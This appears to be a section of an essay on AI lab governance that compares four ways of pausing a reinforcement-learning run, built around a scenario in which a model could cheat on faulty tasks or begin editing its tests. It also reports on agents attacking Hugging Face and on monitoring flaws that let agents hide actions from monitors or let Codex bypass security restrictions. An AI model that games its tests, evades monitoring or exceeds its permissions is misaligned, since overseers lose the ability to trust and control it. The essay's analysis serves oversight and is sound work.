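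Confidence, like pressure, can keep people from stopping a run. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Its reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments.

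A company should reduce how often stopping a run takes courage, rather than conclude, as critics do, that a formal power to stop would change little. If the run waits automatically until a reviewer approves the data, the reviewer only has to withhold approval to keep it on hold. Publishing the number of holds, and how each one ended, would also help outsiders notice a team that never uses its power. OpenAI already lets employees request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, so colleagues can find out when the leadership has gone against advice. But they have to know what to ask for, and OpenAI can limit what it gives them if the information is highly sensitive.

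### Four designs

Suppose that two days into an RL run, a data specialist reads 200 tasks from a newly added batch and finds 14 in which the model could cheat. That is 7 per cent, above the company's 5 per cent limit, but with a sample of this size the true figure could be from about 3.5 to 10.5 per cent. The training team says the model has not exploited any of the 14 so far. Stopping the run might be unnecessary, or it might keep the model from learning a habit that is hard to remove.

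| Design | While nobody decides, the run | Who has the last word | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Continues | Chief executive | Delay works against the warning |
| Hold that expires unless confirmed | Stops, then resumes | Whoever must confirm the hold | Opponents can wait for it to expire |
| Veto that executives can overrule in writing | Stays stopped | Chief executive, with reasons on record | Signing can become routine |
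| Outside reviewer | Depends on the contract or law | Reviewer, if the agreement gives it that power | Slow, and dependent on access |

#### Advice only

Under this design, which is similar to OpenAI's advisory group, the specialist reports the 14 tasks, and a safety committee recommends a hold on Thursday. The chief executive asks for a larger sample. By the time the specialist has read another 800 tasks, the run has been going for a week, even though nobody has rejected the recommendation.

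This design lets an executive weigh the fault against everything else that depends on the run, and it prevents one mistaken committee from stopping the company's work. It is adequate for questions that can wait, such as whether to use less synthetic text in next year's model. It works badly when the run continues during the discussion, because the people who want to go ahead can get their way by doing nothing.

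#### A hold that expires unless confirmed

In this case, the head of safety can stop the run on Tuesday evening without asking anyone, but only for three days. During those three days, staff search the model's attempts for cheating and read more tasks. The run resumes on Friday evening unless a second person has confirmed the hold.

Because the hold is short, a mistake costs little. If two idle weeks cost $8 million, three days cost about $1.7 million. If a three-day hold prevents, on average, half of a $100 million loss, the decision rule from the discussion of thresholds justifies it whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 3.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the two-week hold. A company can therefore give this power to someone fairly junior. It could also limit the number of holds. Four a year would stop training for at most 12 days, or about 3 per cent of the year.

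An executive who dislikes the hold can let it expire, and a training team can answer questions slowly until it does. The time limit could pause whenever investigators are waiting for data from the training team. The person who confirms the hold should also not be responsible for the schedule. A senior researcher from another project would know enough to judge the evidence and would have less reason to let the hold expire.

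#### A veto that executives can overrule in writing

In this version, the head of safety stops the run, and it resumes only if the chief executive signs a statement explaining why it should continue. The chief executive still makes the final decision, as at OpenAI today. The statement might record that the model has not exploited any of the 14 tasks, that staff have removed those tasks, and that monitors will look for cheating in the rest of the batch. If the model then learns to cheat, the board can compare the stated reasons with what happened.

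A confident executive may sign a statement of reasons within minutes. NASA's administrator openly explained his decision to launch Discovery in 2006 over his safety chief's objection, so a requirement to give reasons would probably not have changed it. The requirement is more useful against decisions that nobody would want to defend, such as restarting a run only because a product announcement is due on Monday. It works only if someone reads the statements, so the company should send each one to the board's safety committee within a day or so, and the outside auditor should see all of them.

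The opposite danger is that a run stands idle for a week because the chief executive is travelling. A named deputy can prevent this, as long as the deputy isn't the head of the training team.

#### An outside reviewer

A reviewer from another organisation has no bonus, shares or colleagues at stake, though the company usually controls the reviewer's access and may pay for the review. METR's template for smaller developers already gives outsiders a form of veto over the safety case. METR and Redwood Research's examination of OpenAI's monitoring shows that current practice is far from giving outsiders such a veto.

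The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, beginning a day after OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. One of the flaws they found would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another potential flaw might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, bypass its security restrictions and act with all the permissions of its user.

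OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the repairs. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

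The reviewers found faults but had no say over whether training continued. OpenAI set the conditions for ending its September pause and, as far as it has disclosed, judged for itself that it had met them. It could have given the reviewers limited authority by letting them confirm the repairs before training resumed. That would have required OpenAI to share details that companies fear could reach their competitors.

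A team that visits for three weeks also can't decide quickly enough whether to stop a run over 14 faulty tasks. It could approve the plan for a large run beforehand, including the data mix, the samples and the procedure for repairing faults, and read the record of holds afterwards. Apollo's four-month visit to OpenAI may allow a closer look, but the published accounts describe only a right to investigate and publish, with no right to stop anything.

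#### Combining them

These designs work at different speeds, so a company can use more than one. The head of safety could impose the three-day hold alone. If a senior researcher outside the training team confirmed it, the hold would become a veto that only the chief executive could lift, in writing. An outside reviewer would approve the largest runs before they began and inspect every hold and every overruling afterwards. Advice would be enough for concerns that don't affect a current run or one about to start.

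In the Tuesday case, the head of safety would stop the run that evening and have staff search the first two days of attempts. If they found no cheating, removed the 14 tasks and read enough of the others to show that the fault rate was clearly below 5 per cent, the run could resume on Friday at a cost of about $1.7 million. If they found that the model had begun to edit its tests, the researcher would confirm the hold, and the developer would return to a checkpoint from before the new batch. A chief executive who still wanted to continue could do so only by signing a statement that the model was learning to cheat and that the run should go on.
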